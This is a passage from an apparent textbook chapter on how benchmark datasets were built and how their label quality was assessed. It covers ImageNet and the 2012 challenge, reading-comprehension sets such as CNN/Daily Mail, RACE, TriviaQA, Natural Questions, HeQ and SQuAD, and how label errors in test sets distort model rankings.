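Workers correcting the Treebank's tags could replace a wrong tag with any other on the list. ImageNet workers could only accept or reject the one label that the search query had supplied, and did not know what the other categories were. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) studied how this affected the labels.

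The researchers took 10,000 images from the validation set of the ImageNet challenge, ten for each of its 1,000 categories. For each image, they gathered about 14 candidate labels from the official label and the top guesses of ten models. Workers first judged each candidate on its own, as in the original procedure. Other workers then saw the most plausible candidates side by side, chose one label for each distinct object, and said which object was the main one.

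More than a fifth of the images contained objects from at least two ImageNet categories. In nearly a third of these, most workers thought the main object was something other than the official label. For instance, one photograph is labelled "feather boa", but the workers picked the sunglasses. When workers judged labels one at a time, they accepted some other label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of all images, but they accepted far fewer labels when they had to choose between them.

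This figure is compatible with the 99.7% that Deng and colleagues reported because the two measure different things. The earlier check was whether an image belonged in its category, and a photograph of a person in sunglasses and a feather boa does contain a feather boa. It did not cover whether "feather boa" was the best of 1,000 labels, which is what a model has to determine in the challenge. The search engine results had in effect already determined the label, and the workers had little opportunity to correct it.

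Models lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on images with several objects, but the loss almost disappeared when Tsipras and colleagues counted the label of any object in the image as correct. So some of the recorded errors were reasonable answers. But models also did much better than chance at giving the official label when workers considered another object the main one, so they must have used regularities in the collection that people do not. For example, a spiked German helmet often appears with a military uniform. A model can learn that ImageNet labels such images as the helmet, but this is of little use for recognising objects elsewhere. Besides these ambiguous labels, test sets also contain labels that are plainly wrong.

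### The annual challenge and the result of 2012

Most researchers who say "ImageNet" mean the annual challenge that ran from 2010 to 2017. It used 1,000 of the categories, about 1.2 million training images, and test images that the organisers collected for it. After the first year, they kept the test answers secret. About 120 of the categories were dog breeds, because the organisers wanted to test whether models could tell very similar categories apart.

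Each image had only one official label, even if it showed several objects. A system that answered "apple" for a picture of an apple and a strawberry could therefore be marked wrong because the official label was "strawberry". To avoid this unfairness, the organisers let a system give five labels per image and counted an error only if the official label was not among them. The top-5 error is the share of images with such an error.

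Russakovsky and colleagues report the results up to 2014. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, gives the later ones.

| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (University of Toronto) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

Some categories changed between 2010 and 2012, but the size of the task stayed about the same. A trained person's error is about 5%, according to the textbook. This is a rough comparison because the original measurements covered only two trained annotators.

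The big drop in error came in 2012 with SuperVision, now better known as AlexNet. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) describe it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their 2012 paper with new remarks. SuperVision had an error of 16.4% when trained only on the challenge's own data, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo. The often-quoted figure of 15.3% comes from a SuperVision entry that also used images from the rest of ImageNet.

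The runner-up computed hand-designed descriptions of small patches of each image, summarised them as a long list of numbers, and trained a classifier on the list. Krizhevsky and colleagues gave their network almost raw pixels. In the first layer of a convolutional network, small filters slide over the image and respond to simple patterns such as edges or patches of colour. Later layers respond to combinations of these patterns, and the final layers compute a probability for each category. Training produces the filters, so nobody has to design them. It starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to make the correct label more probable. The Krizhevsky network had 60 million weights in eight layers.

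### Did the datasets cause the progress?

Krizhevsky and colleagues give ImageNet much of the credit for their network's success. They write that the ideas behind the network went back to the 1980s, but that deep networks needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation" to work well. They describe the "essential missing ingredient" as a labelled dataset large enough to show what such networks could do.

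The challenge results show that the data alone weren't enough. Every team in 2012 could train on the same 1.2 million images, so the winner's lead over the runner-up must have come from its model and the computing power used to train it. Older methods had been trained on the images since 2010, and their lowest error rate had fallen only from 28.2% to about 26%.

There is less direct evidence on whether the data were necessary. The network tended to memorise its training images even with 1.2 million of them. To prevent this, Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it on random crops and mirror images, and on each training step switched off a random half of the units in two of its layers, a technique called dropout. When either measure was removed, the network overfitted substantially. A network of this size would presumably have done much worse if trained on earlier collections, which had only tens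 of thousands of images. This fits the results on the small digit benchmarks, where support vector machines kept up with neural networks.

A direct test would be to train the network and the runner-up's method on 10,000, 100,000 and a million images, with the same computing budget. If the older method were more accurate on the small sets and less accurate on the large ones, this would show that dataset size determined when neural networks overtook older methods. If the network were more accurate at every size, it would seem more likely that ImageNet drew attention to an advantage the network already had.

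Krizhevsky and colleagues did measure several changes separately, though each on only one network:

| Change | Reduction in top-5 error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Averaging five networks instead of using one | 1.8 |
| Training first on the full ImageNet release of about 15 million images | 1.6 |
| A larger network on two graphics processors, compared with one about half the size on one | 1.2 |
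| Normalising the responses of neighbouring filters | 1.2 |
| Letting the regions that the network summarises overlap | 0.3 |

A single network without the extra images had an error of 18.2%, still eight points better than the runner-up. None of the listed changes is large enough to account for that lead. A network that used about twelve times as many images, and also had an extra layer, had an error only 1.6 points lower. But this comparison measures how much more images helped a team that already had 1.2 million, so it can't be used to estimate how much the first million helped.

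The effect of processors is hard to separate from the effect of design, because one change in design also made training faster. Training took five to six days on two graphics processors, whose memory limited the size of the network. Krizhevsky and colleagues replaced the usual function in each artificial neuron with a simpler one, max(0, *x*). In a small test, a network with this function reached the same training error six times faster. They say they could not have experimented with such large networks without it.

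Russakovsky and colleagues tried to separate the effect of more data from the effect of better methods on a second task in the challenge, in which a system must find and outline every object in an image. The best score rose from 22.6% in 2013 to 43.9% in 2014, but the training set had also grown. Training one team's 2013 system on the new data raised its score by 3.7 points, from 22.6% to 26.3%. The same team's improved method, also trained on the new data, added another 5.7 points to reach 32.0%. In other comparisons, the extra data added between one and four points. Russakovsky and colleagues concluded that most of the 21-point rise came from better methods.

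This comparison is good evidence about that one year because it changes one thing at a time. But the new training set had only about 15% more images and 38% more outlined objects, so the comparison cannot show what a tenfold increase would do. The winning system had also trained on the much larger collection for the main task.

The quality of the labels matters as well as their number. Deng and colleagues tested this with a simple method that classifies an image by the categories of the 100 most similar images in a collection. It recognised 16 kinds of animal better with images that workers had checked than with the raw search results. The method was the same both times, so the checking made the difference, at least for this early technique.

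In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model to ImageNet results to estimate how much of the progress came from data, computing power and algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) summarises their estimates as 25% to 70% of the gains from algorithms, 30% to 55% from computing power, and 10% to 30% from data. Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result every nine months, with a plausible range of four to 25 months.

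A share of 10% to 30% for data is compatible with labelled data having been indispensable. Erdil and Besiroglu use Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds the factors in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. Suppose that neither more data nor faster processors alone would reduce the error, but that both together would reduce it by 10 points. Whichever factor is added second gets all 10 points, so each gets five on average, even though there would have been no progress if either had been missing. The share also covers progress on ImageNet itself, where the standard training set has not changed since 2012, so data hardly varied and cannot explain much of the variation in results.

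The parsing scores have the same limitation. Because the trees stayed fixed while everything else changed, the scores are useful for comparing models but don't show what would have happened with half as many trees. For both datasets, the best-supported conclusion is that the labels made certain methods possible, and that better methods and computing then produced most of the measured gains.

The datasets may also have mattered as tests, not only as training data. *Introduction to Computer Vision* argues that shared competitions drive progress and that a big labelled dataset alone does not. But a competition alone was not enough either. PASCAL VOC, an earlier challenge with 20 categories and about 20,000 images, had run since 2005 without neural networks taking over. The new element in 2012 was a clear result on a hard test that the field already accepted.

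AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet challenge quickly persuaded researchers to use deep convolutional networks. Many researchers in computer vision had believed that a good system had to be designed by hand. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and others on the grounds that neural networks gave no insight into how to design a vision system. In 2013 the challenge attracted 24 teams, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks.

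Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed the careers of more than 5,000 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences in the decade before 2012. Those with successful records or established teams adapted more slowly to the new methods. After 2012, researchers who stayed close to their earlier topics published more papers, but their work had less impact.

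These are correlations, and Bao and colleagues assume that the change began with the 2012 result, so their study can't show that ImageNet caused it. Repeating the field's development with another dataset would give better evidence, and researchers have since approximated this by rebuilding ImageNet's test set and by assembling a deliberately different collection called ImageNot.

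## The trade-off between the quality and the size of question sets

Writing a reading question takes more work than labelling a photograph with a single word, because someone has to think of the question, phrase it clearly and find the answer in the text. Reading datasets therefore stayed small while ImageNet grew to millions of images. In 2015 most reading datasets still covered a few hundred texts, too few to train a large neural network.

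Researchers then found cheaper ways to get questions. They wrote programs that blank out words in existing text, and they collected questions that people had already written for exams and quizzes or typed into search engines. These sources supplied more questions, but each introduced a different kind of bad question.

### Questions written by hand

Hirschman and colleagues bought school exercises with about 120 stories for their Deep Read system. If each story has five questions, as in the example they print, the set has roughly 600 questions, half of them for testing.

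Progress is hard to measure with only a few hundred questions. If a system answers 40% of 300 test questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points either way. Hirschman and colleagues added tools to their program step by step, such as tools for recognising names and for working out who "he" refers to, and several of the gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

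Some of these professionally written questions also didn't suit the scoring method. The program answered with a whole sentence from the story, and an annotator listed the acceptable sentences in advance. One question asks for the name of the national library. One sentence in the story names the Library of Congress, and the next calls it "our national library" but uses "it" instead of the name. The annotator accepted neither sentence. No sentence was accepted for 11% of the test questions, so no program could score above 89%.

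For *MCTest*, Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013) paid crowdworkers to write both stories and questions. Each worker wrote a story for a young child, usually 150 to 300 words long, and four questions with four answer options each. The online form rejected words that a seven-year-old probably wouldn't know. The researchers asked for fiction so that a system could not look up the answers elsewhere. They used crowdworkers instead of published tests partly because they wanted to give the data away.

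A worker earned $2.50 per story and typically took 22 minutes. Ten other workers then took the test and rated it for 15 cents each, bringing the cost to $4 per story, or $1 per question.

Richardson and colleagues also read all of the first 160 stories and corrected two-thirds of them. For the next 500, they instead screened writers with a 20-sentence test of whether they could spot mistakes such as "You're car is very old." In a blind comparison of 20 stories, those by screened writers averaged 4.3 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.2 for the others. Screened writers also chose more varied subjects, with 30% of their stories about animals, compared with 73% for unscreened writers.

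One person used the raters' answers to find which of the 500 stories needed attention, and finished checking them in a day. This cut the editing cost to a tenth. Raters answered 96.9% of the questions on these stories correctly, compared with 97.7% on the hand-edited stories, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Richardson and colleagues also tried to keep programs from succeeding by matching words. If the right answer appeared in the story, at least two wrong ones had to appear too. Two of each story's four questions also had to require more than one sentence of the story to answer. This second rule made less difference than they had hoped. In the set of 500 stories, a simple program that looks for matching words answered 56% of the multi-sentence questions correctly and 60% of the others.

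MCTest has 660 stories and 2,640 questions. The questions are good enough to compare systems, but the larger of its two parts has only 1,200 questions for training.

### Questions made by a program

In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) found a way to produce questions almost for free. CNN and the Daily Mail publish a few bullet points with each online article, which summarise it in different words. A program removes a name from a bullet point, and the system being tested has to use the article to restore it. Each name in a bullet point yields a separate question. About 300,000 articles produced 1.4 million questions, which would have cost $1.4 million at MCTest's rate.

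A system can often fill such a gap without the article. In the Daily Mail headline "The hi-tech bra that helps you beat breast X", for example, it is easy to guess that X is "cancer". Hermann and colleagues therefore used a second program to replace every mention of the same person, place or organisation with a code. In one story, the television presenter Jeremy Clarkson becomes "ent212". The question is which producer will not press charges against ent212, and the answer is "ent193". The codes change each time the system processes the story, so it can't learn anything about ent212 from other articles. Hermann and colleagues concluded that performance on these questions "truly measures reading comprehension capability".

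Facebook's Children's Book Test makes questions without summaries. In *The Goldilocks Principle*, Hill, Bordes and colleagues (2015) took 20 consecutive sentences from a children's book and removed a word from the 21st. The system chooses the missing word from ten candidates. In one item, Mr. Baxter warns a new teacher called Esther that a Mr. Cropper dislikes female teachers. She then meets Cropper, finds him handsome and polite, and feels relieved. The question is "She thought that Mr. ____ had exaggerated matters a little." Both names fit the sentence, so a reader has to remember that Baxter gave the warning.

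Many of the other gaps require much less. Hill and colleagues found that people need the wider story to restore names and nouns, but not common verbs and prepositions. Later researchers mostly used only the questions about names and common nouns, about 230,000 of the 669,343 training questions. The 10,000 test questions also come from only five books, so they are less varied than one would expect from their number.

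Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2016), in *Embracing data abundance*, applied the same procedure to more than 10,000 books. Their collection, BookTest, has 14.1 million training questions.

### A hand check of 100 CNN questions

Nobody had read more than a small fraction of the CNN questions, so it was unclear what answering them required. In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) drew 100 questions at random from the development set and sorted them by hand.

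| Category | What the reader has to work with | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The same words surround the name in the article | 13 |
| Paraphrase | One sentence in the article has the same meaning | 41 |
| Partial clue | Some words or ideas overlap, without a full match | 19 |
| Several sentences | The answer depends on more than one sentence | 2 |
| Coreference error | The program gave out the codes wrongly | 8 |
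| Ambiguous or too hard | A person can't answer with confidence | 17 |

For 54 of the 100 questions, a single sentence in the article gives the answer in the same words or in a paraphrase. Only two questions depend on several sentences. The sample is small, but the true share of such questions is unlikely to be above 7%. The codes did force systems to use the article, as Hermann and colleagues intended, but systems rarely had to do more than find the right sentence.

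The codes also spoiled some questions. One faulty question is about a rapper who cancels a show for an organisation. The program failed to recognise two mentions of the organisation as the same and gave them different codes, so the question uses one code and the article another. Another question, which Chen and colleagues classed as too hard, asks whose plane crash people blamed on pilot error and snow. The article describes a small aircraft carrying several people, but codes have replaced all their names, so a reader can only guess which person the summary named.

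These two groups make up 25% of the sample, and they limit what any system can score. If *u* is the share of unanswerable questions and *g* is the share of those that a system gets right by luck, the highest possible score is

ceiling = (1 − *u*) + *u* × *g*

With *u* = 0.25 and no lucky guesses, this is 75%. An article contains about 26 different names, so blind guessing adds only one percentage point. Systems can guess better, for example by choosing names that occur often. Chen and colleagues' neural network correctly answered four of the 25 bad questions and 70 of the 75 sound ones.

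The estimate of 25% has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 100), or 4.3 points, so its 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 8.5 points. The true share of bad questions could therefore be anywhere from 16.5% to 33.5%, which puts the ceiling, not counting lucky guesses, between 66.5% and 83.5%. Narrowing the margin to two points would require reading about 1,800 questions.

This calculation also assumes that Chen and colleagues judged every question correctly, and "too hard" is partly a matter of opinion. But another result supports it. Five copies of their network, combined, scored 77.6% on the full CNN test set, about what one would expect from a nearly perfect reader with a few lucky guesses. Less than a year after the dataset's release, Chen and colleagues concluded that it left little room for more sophisticated methods to do better.

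### Questions from school exams

Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017) built *RACE* from questions that experts had already written. They collected 519,878 questions from three public websites, all from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18, and kept 97,687 of them.

Programs did most of the filtering, removing duplicate articles, questions without exactly four options, and questions that relied on pictures, tables or underlined words. One website stored its answers as images, so Lai and colleagues ran two text-recognition programs on each image and discarded the answer if the two readings differed.

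Exam questions can test things that filling in a blanked-out name cannot, such as which title best suits a passage or what the author thinks of an award. They can also require inferring something the text doesn't state. For example, one passage gives a park's opening hours as 8 am to 5 pm, and the reader has to work out how many hours a day it is open.

Lai and colleagues had crowdworkers sort 500 of RACE's questions into categories like those of Chen and colleagues. About 26% required information from several sentences, compared with 2% for CNN and 12% for SQuAD. About 6% were ambiguous or unanswerable, compared with 25% for CNN. However, different people sorted the questions for each dataset. The crowdworkers who sorted RACE also answered only 73% of its questions correctly, so they may have misjudged what some questions required.

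The 94.5% human score that Lai and colleagues quote for RACE is the share of questions they judged valid in a sample they checked. It is a ceiling like the one calculated above, not a score that people achieved. The best neural model they tested reached 44%, against 25% for guessing, so bad questions were not yet holding systems back.

RACE has its own limits. Its passages are for learners of English and use simpler vocabulary and grammar than news or Wikipedia. Its size is also limited by the number of old exams available.

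### Questions from quizzes and search engines

People who write questions with the passage in front of them often borrow its words, which helps a program find the answer. To avoid this, researchers used questions written by people who had not seen the passage.

For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) took 95,956 questions with their answers from 14 quiz websites. They then searched Bing for each question and kept the pages that contained the answer, excluding quiz sites. They also added Wikipedia articles about people and things named in the question. This gave about six documents per question and more than 650,000 combinations of question, answer and document.

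Joshi and colleagues assumed that a document containing the answer also supports it, an approach known as distant supervision. This assumption often fails. For example, one question asks which 1961 film the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War inspired. A page that only describes *The Guns of Navarone* as a 1961 war film contains the answer, but doesn't show that the campaign inspired the film.

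To check how often the evidence was insufficient, an annotator tried to answer more than 2,300 of the questions and skipped those without enough evidence. The evidence was sufficient for about 80% of the questions with Wikipedia articles and 75% of those with other web pages. Joshi and colleagues give 80% as human performance on TriviaQA, but the remaining 20% mostly reflects insufficient evidence, not poor reading. They used the questions that the annotator answered correctly as a smaller, verified test set.

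TriviaQA's questions were harder than SQuAD's. In a sample of 100 questions paired with Wikipedia articles, 40% required information from several sentences, over three times SQuAD's rate. A neural model that scored 68% on SQuAD scored 40% on TriviaQA.

Search engines have far more questions than quiz sites. For *MS MARCO*, Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016) took 1,010,916 questions from Bing's logs, including their spelling mistakes. One query was "will I qualify for osap if i'm new in Canada". For each query, a human editor read about ten passages that Bing had found and either wrote an answer or marked the question as unanswerable. The editors found some queries difficult, especially on subjects they didn't know. The written answers also have the same scoring problem as other free text.

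Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, in *Natural Questions*, criticise MS MARCO for not reporting how good its labels are. Their dataset pairs each Google query with a Wikipedia page from the top five search results. An annotator decides whether the query is a clear factual question, then looks for a paragraph, table or list that answers it and marks a short answer within it if there is one. Annotators rejected 14% of the queries and found no suitable answer on the page for another 37%. The dataset includes both groups because a useful system has to recognise when it has no answer.

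An annotation took 80 seconds on average. At that rate, labelling the 307,373 training questions once took about 6,800 hours.

Four experts then checked a sample of 139 of the longer answers. They found 59% clearly correct, 31% debatable and 10% wrong. Kwiatkowski and colleagues count the debatable ones as correct, which gives the 90% precision they report. One debatable answer was "Yuri Gagarin", to a question about the first person to see Earth from space. He was the first person in space, but the passage doesn't establish that his capsule had a window.

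The researchers also collected labels from 24 more annotators for the same sample. One annotator scored against five others had an F1 of 73%, while the most popular choice among 20 annotators had an F1 of 87%. So a single label is often only one of several reasonable opinions. For example, when asked where blood goes after it leaves the right ventricle, the 25 annotators marked 11 different short answers, all correct.

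Search queries come from people who want to know something, but the queries in a dataset are not a random sample of what people ask. Natural Questions includes only queries of at least eight words that several users entered, and its filters remove most "how to" questions.

| Dataset | Source of the questions | Answer format | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Read exercises | Educational publisher | Short answer | about 600 |
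| MCTest | Crowdworkers | Multiple choice | 2,640 |
| TriviaQA | Quiz websites | Short answer found in a document | 95,956 |
| RACE | School exams | Multiple choice | 97,687 |
| SQuAD | Crowdworkers reading Wikipedia | Span | over 100,000 |
| Natural Questions | Google queries | Paragraph and span, or no answer | 323,045 |
| Children's Book Test | Program, from children's books | Cloze with ten options | 687,343 |
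| MS MARCO | Bing queries | Free text | 1,010,916 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Program, from news summaries | Cloze | 1.4 million |
| BookTest | Program, from books | Cloze with ten options | 14.1 million |

### How much a larger training set helps

BookTest allows a fairly direct test of the effect of size, because Bajgar and colleagues built it in the same way as the Children's Book Test but made it more than 60 times larger. They trained the same kind of model on each dataset and tested both models on the original test questions. The table also shows the best result from newer models that other groups had trained on the original data, and the human scores that Hill and colleagues measured.

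| Model and training data | Names | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|
| One model, original data | 68.6% | 63.4% |
| Several newer models combined, original data | 72.0% | 71.0% |
| One model, BookTest | 76.2% | 80.8% |
| Several models combined, BookTest | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| People | 81.6% | 81.6% |

More data raised the single model's score by 7.6 points on names and 17.4 on common nouns. New designs had gained much less, with their best combined models scoring one or two points above combined models of the older design.

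The gain came from far more computing power as well as more data. Training took about two hours on the original questions and two weeks on BookTest. But a small model would probably have gained little from two weeks of training on the original 230,000 questions, since it would soon have started to memorise them.

Bajgar and colleagues also trained the model on a part of BookTest no larger than the original data. It scored about 10 points lower on the original test than when trained on the original data, even though both collections come from the same online library and the same procedure. A dataset from a different source has this kind of disadvantage, and some of BookTest's millions of extra questions served only to offset it.

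The combined models beat the human score on common nouns but not on names. Even the result for common nouns is doubtful, because the human score was probably too low. Ten of Bajgar's colleagues, none of them native English speakers, tried 100 validation questions that the combined models had got wrong. They correctly answered 66% of the questions about names and 82% of those about common nouns.

### Better questions at the same size

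Two Hebrew datasets make it possible to compare questions of different quality while keeping their number the same. The older dataset, ParaShoot, follows SQuAD's method. Cohen, Merhav and colleagues (2023) used a similar format for *HeQ* but supervised the writing much more closely. They gave applicants a trial task, trained each annotator individually with comments on their questions, and dismissed those who didn't improve. They asked for varied questions that required some inference and didn't repeat the text's wording. HeQ has 30,147 questions, about half on Wikipedia and half on technology news, with 90% for training.

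Cohen and colleagues trained the same multilingual model on ParaShoot and on different amounts of HeQ, and tested it on HeQ's test set. They report F1 and their own score, which suits Hebrew better because it gives partial credit for words with mostly the same letters. "In the house" is a single word in Hebrew, so when that is the correct answer, a system that answers "house" gets no credit under F1.

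| Training data | Questions | F1 | Adapted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaShoot | about 1,700 | 51.1 | 59.2 |
| Part of HeQ | 1,700 | 59.3 | 67.8 |
| Part of HeQ | 15,000 | 67.5 | 75.3 |
| All HeQ training questions | about 27,000 | 71.4 | 78.2 |

Training on HeQ's questions gave an F1 score about eight points higher than training on the same number of ParaShoot's. Increasing the HeQ set from 1,700 to 15,000 questions added another eight points, so on these figures, better questions helped about as much as having nine times as many.

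But the test questions came from HeQ, so the model trained on HeQ had the advantage seen with BookTest, where it was worth about 10 points between two nearly identical sources. That is more than the whole gap here. As better evidence, Cohen and colleagues report that training on the equal-sized part of HeQ also gave higher scores than training on ParaShoot when both were tested on ParaShoot's own test set, which the advantage can't explain. This result still doesn't show which improvement mattered, since HeQ differs from ParaShoot in its sources, the difficulty of its questions and the amount of checking.

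Adding more questions also continued to help, though each additional question helped less. The last 12,000 or so questions raised F1 by four points. Cohen and colleagues think that further progress in Hebrew will require a dataset of more than 100,000 questions.

### Errors in training data and errors in tests

Wrong labels harm training sets and test sets in different ways. During training, a model adjusts to patterns that recur across many examples. Scattered errors have little in common, so they partly cancel out in a large enough training set. For example, if the CNN training questions were as faulty as the sample that Chen and colleagues read, about a quarter of them were useless, yet the network trained on them correctly answered 70 of the 75 sound questions in the sample.

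Labelling errors that follow a pattern do more harm than random ones, because a model can learn the pattern. One TriviaQA question asks which 1961 film was inspired by the Dodecanese campaign of the Second World War. In training, a model gets credit for choosing *The Guns of Navarone* even from a page that never mentions the campaign. Enough examples like this could teach it to pick any film from the right year.

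In a test set, more data doesn't make errors cancel out. A million test questions with 6% wrong labels still have 6% wrong labels. Suppose system A answers 90% of the sound questions correctly and system B answers 92%. If neither ever gives one of the wrong stored answers, they score 84.6% and 86.5%, so both look worse and the gap between them shrinks slightly. But suppose A gives the stored answer on 40% of the mislabelled questions, and B on only 5%:

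A: 0.94 × 90% + 0.06 × 40% = 87.0%

B: 0.94 × 92% + 0.06 × 5% = 86.8%

The worse of two systems can rank first when it has learned patterns specific to the people or programs that produced the labels.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated how common label errors are in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. A program flagged labels that a trained model rated as improbable, and crowdworkers then checked them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and in ImageNet's validation set at least 6% were. These are minimum figures because the crowdworkers checked only flagged labels.

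Northcutt and colleagues also found that labelling errors can affect which model researchers choose. Larger networks reproduced the wrong labels more often, while smaller ones were sometimes more accurate on the same images once the labels were corrected. On ImageNet, an 18-layer network would overtake a 50-layer one if the share of mislabelled images rose by 6%.

Tests for language models have similar faults. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had experts recheck questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.5% of the questions contain an error, and they found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. These errors mattered little when systems got half the questions wrong, but they could account for most of the mistakes made by a system that scores above 90%.

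Test sets are small enough to check carefully even when the training data is not. Natural Questions has one label for each training question but five for each of its 15,672 development and test questions. A system must find an answer if at least two of the five annotators did, and it gets credit for any answer that one of them chose. At 80 seconds each, the extra labels took about 1,400 hours, and doing the same for the training set would have taken another 27,000. Similarly, Cohen and colleagues checked every development and test question in HeQ by hand but reviewed only about a third of the dataset as a whole.

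## How SQuAD was collected and scored

Rajpurkar and colleagues wanted a dataset large enough to train neural networks, with questions written by people. To keep costs down, they gave each worker four minutes to write up to five questions about a paragraph and highlight the answers in it. Highlighted answers also made automatic scoring easy. The time limit and the highlighting both restricted the kinds of questions workers could write. The team's way of measuring human performance later led newspapers to report that computers could read better than people.

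### From Wikipedia to 107,785 questions

The team sampled 536 articles from the top 10,000 pages of the English Wikipedia by PageRank, which rates a page by the number and prominence of the pages that link to it. A program split the articles into paragraphs, removed images and tables, and dropped paragraphs shorter than 500 characters. This left 23,215 paragraphs, on subjects from musicians to abstract concepts. Miller, Krauth and colleagues report in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) that some shorter paragraphs remain because the team adopted the length rule only midway through.

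The team hired question writers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and required them to have completed at least 1,000 tasks, with 97% of their work accepted. Writers saw one paragraph at a time in an online form. They typed a question and then highlighted the shortest stretch of text that answered it. Above every paragraph, the form displayed a reminder to ask hard questions and not to reuse the paragraph's words. It also disabled copying and pasting.

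Question writers earned $9 an hour, or 60 cents for the four minutes they spent on each paragraph. They wrote 107,785 questions, an average of 4.6 per paragraph, so each question cost about 13 cents in wages and the whole set about $14,000. SQuAD is about 40 times the size of MCTest, which cost $1 per question, including checking.

Most of SQuAD's questions are in the training set, and each of these has only the answer given by the worker who wrote it. For the development and test sets, the team paid other workers to answer each question without seeing the first answer, so these questions have at least three answers each. The team recommended a pace of five questions in two minutes, and workers could leave a question blank if they thought the paragraph didn't answer it.

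### What the format left out

Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledged that requiring a highlighted answer might exclude the interpretive questions found in school tests. An essay from the University of Houston cites a college entrance exam question that asks what an author means to convey by describing a woman's "light step flying to keep time with his long stride". The right answer is shared enthusiasm, which a reader must infer from how the two characters behave.

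The answers that writers highlighted are more varied than the blanked-out names in the CNN questions. About 33% are names, 32% are common noun phrases such as "property damage", and 20% are dates or other numbers. Only 3.7% are whole clauses, such as "to avoid trivialization". Explaining why something happened often takes a clause, so questions about reasons are probably rare.

The format also guarantees that the answer is somewhere in the paragraph, so a system can pick the phrase that seems most related to the question without checking that the text supports it. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang point this out in *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), which added unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. If the answer must be a year and the paragraph mentions only one, the system can answer correctly without understanding anything else.

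Showing writers the paragraph meant that the evidence for an answer was nearly always present, whereas many of TriviaQA's documents lack it. But it also led writers to borrow the paragraph's wording, since disabling copy and paste does not stop anyone from retyping a phrase. For example, one paragraph contains the sentence "Students thronged to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak", and the question "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?" repeats six of its words in a row.

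Rajpurkar and colleagues built a simple statistical model, a logistic regression, that weighed features such as matching words for each candidate answer. It chose a phrase from the correct sentence 79.3% of the time but gave the exact answer to only about 40% of questions. Most of its errors came from choosing the wrong words within the correct sentence.

### How the questions differ from the text

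To find out what kind of reasoning the questions required, Rajpurkar and colleagues drew four questions from each of the 48 articles in the development set and sorted these 192 questions by hand. A question could belong to several categories.

| What the reader has to deal with | Share | Example question | Relevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different sentence structure | 64.1% | What Shakespeare scholar is currently on the faculty? | A list of current faculty that includes "Shakespeare scholar David Bevington" |
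| Synonyms | 33.3% | What is the Rankine cycle sometimes called? | The cycle is "sometimes referred to as a practical Carnot cycle" |
| Several sentences | 13.6% | What collection does the V&A Theatre & Performance galleries hold? | "They hold" a national collection, where "they" refers to the galleries in an earlier sentence |
| General knowledge | 9.1% | Which governing bodies have veto power? | The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union have it |
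| Ambiguity | 6.1% | What is the main goal of criminal punishment? | Crime control is "a major goal" |

Every question in the sample differed from the text in its words or its structure, so the instruction to writers had some effect. But only 13.6% of the questions required combining sentences. Miller and colleagues later sorted another 192 development questions into the same categories and found that 8.9% needed several sentences and 1.6% were ambiguous. With samples this small, the difference in multi-sentence questions could easily be chance. The drop in ambiguous questions is less likely to be chance, and probably reflects how strict each team was.

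Rajpurkar and colleagues also wanted to measure the difference in sentence structure automatically, for every question. Their measure, syntactic divergence, uses dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. In "first department store", for example, "first" is linked to "store" because it describes it. A program calculates the measure in three steps:

1. It finds a word that occurs in both the question and the sentence containing the answer.
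2. It follows the links from that word to the question word ("what", "who") in the question, and from the same word to the answer in the sentence.
3. It counts the changes needed to turn one chain of links into the other. Adding or removing a link costs 1 and replacing one costs 2. If the question and the sentence share several words, the program uses the one with the lowest total.

Take the question "What department store is thought to be the first in the world?" The sentence with the answer is "Bainbridge's is often cited as the world's first department store." Starting from the shared word "first", the chains are:

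Question: first – thought – store – what

Sentence: first – store – cited – Bainbridge's

The links in the question are a complement ("first" completes "thought to be"), a subject ("store" is the subject of "thought") and a determiner ("what" goes with "store"). The links in the sentence are an adjective modifier, a noun modifier and a subject, so the two share only the subject link. To turn the question's links into the sentence's, replacing the complement with one modifier counts as 2, and adding the other modifier and removing the determiner count as 1 each, which gives a divergence of 4.

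The Wittenberg question has a divergence of 0 because "who went" and "students thronged" have the same structure. The measure doesn't count the difference between "went" and "thronged". A question with a divergence of 0 can still be hard, since a wrong phrase elsewhere in the paragraph may fit its structure equally well.

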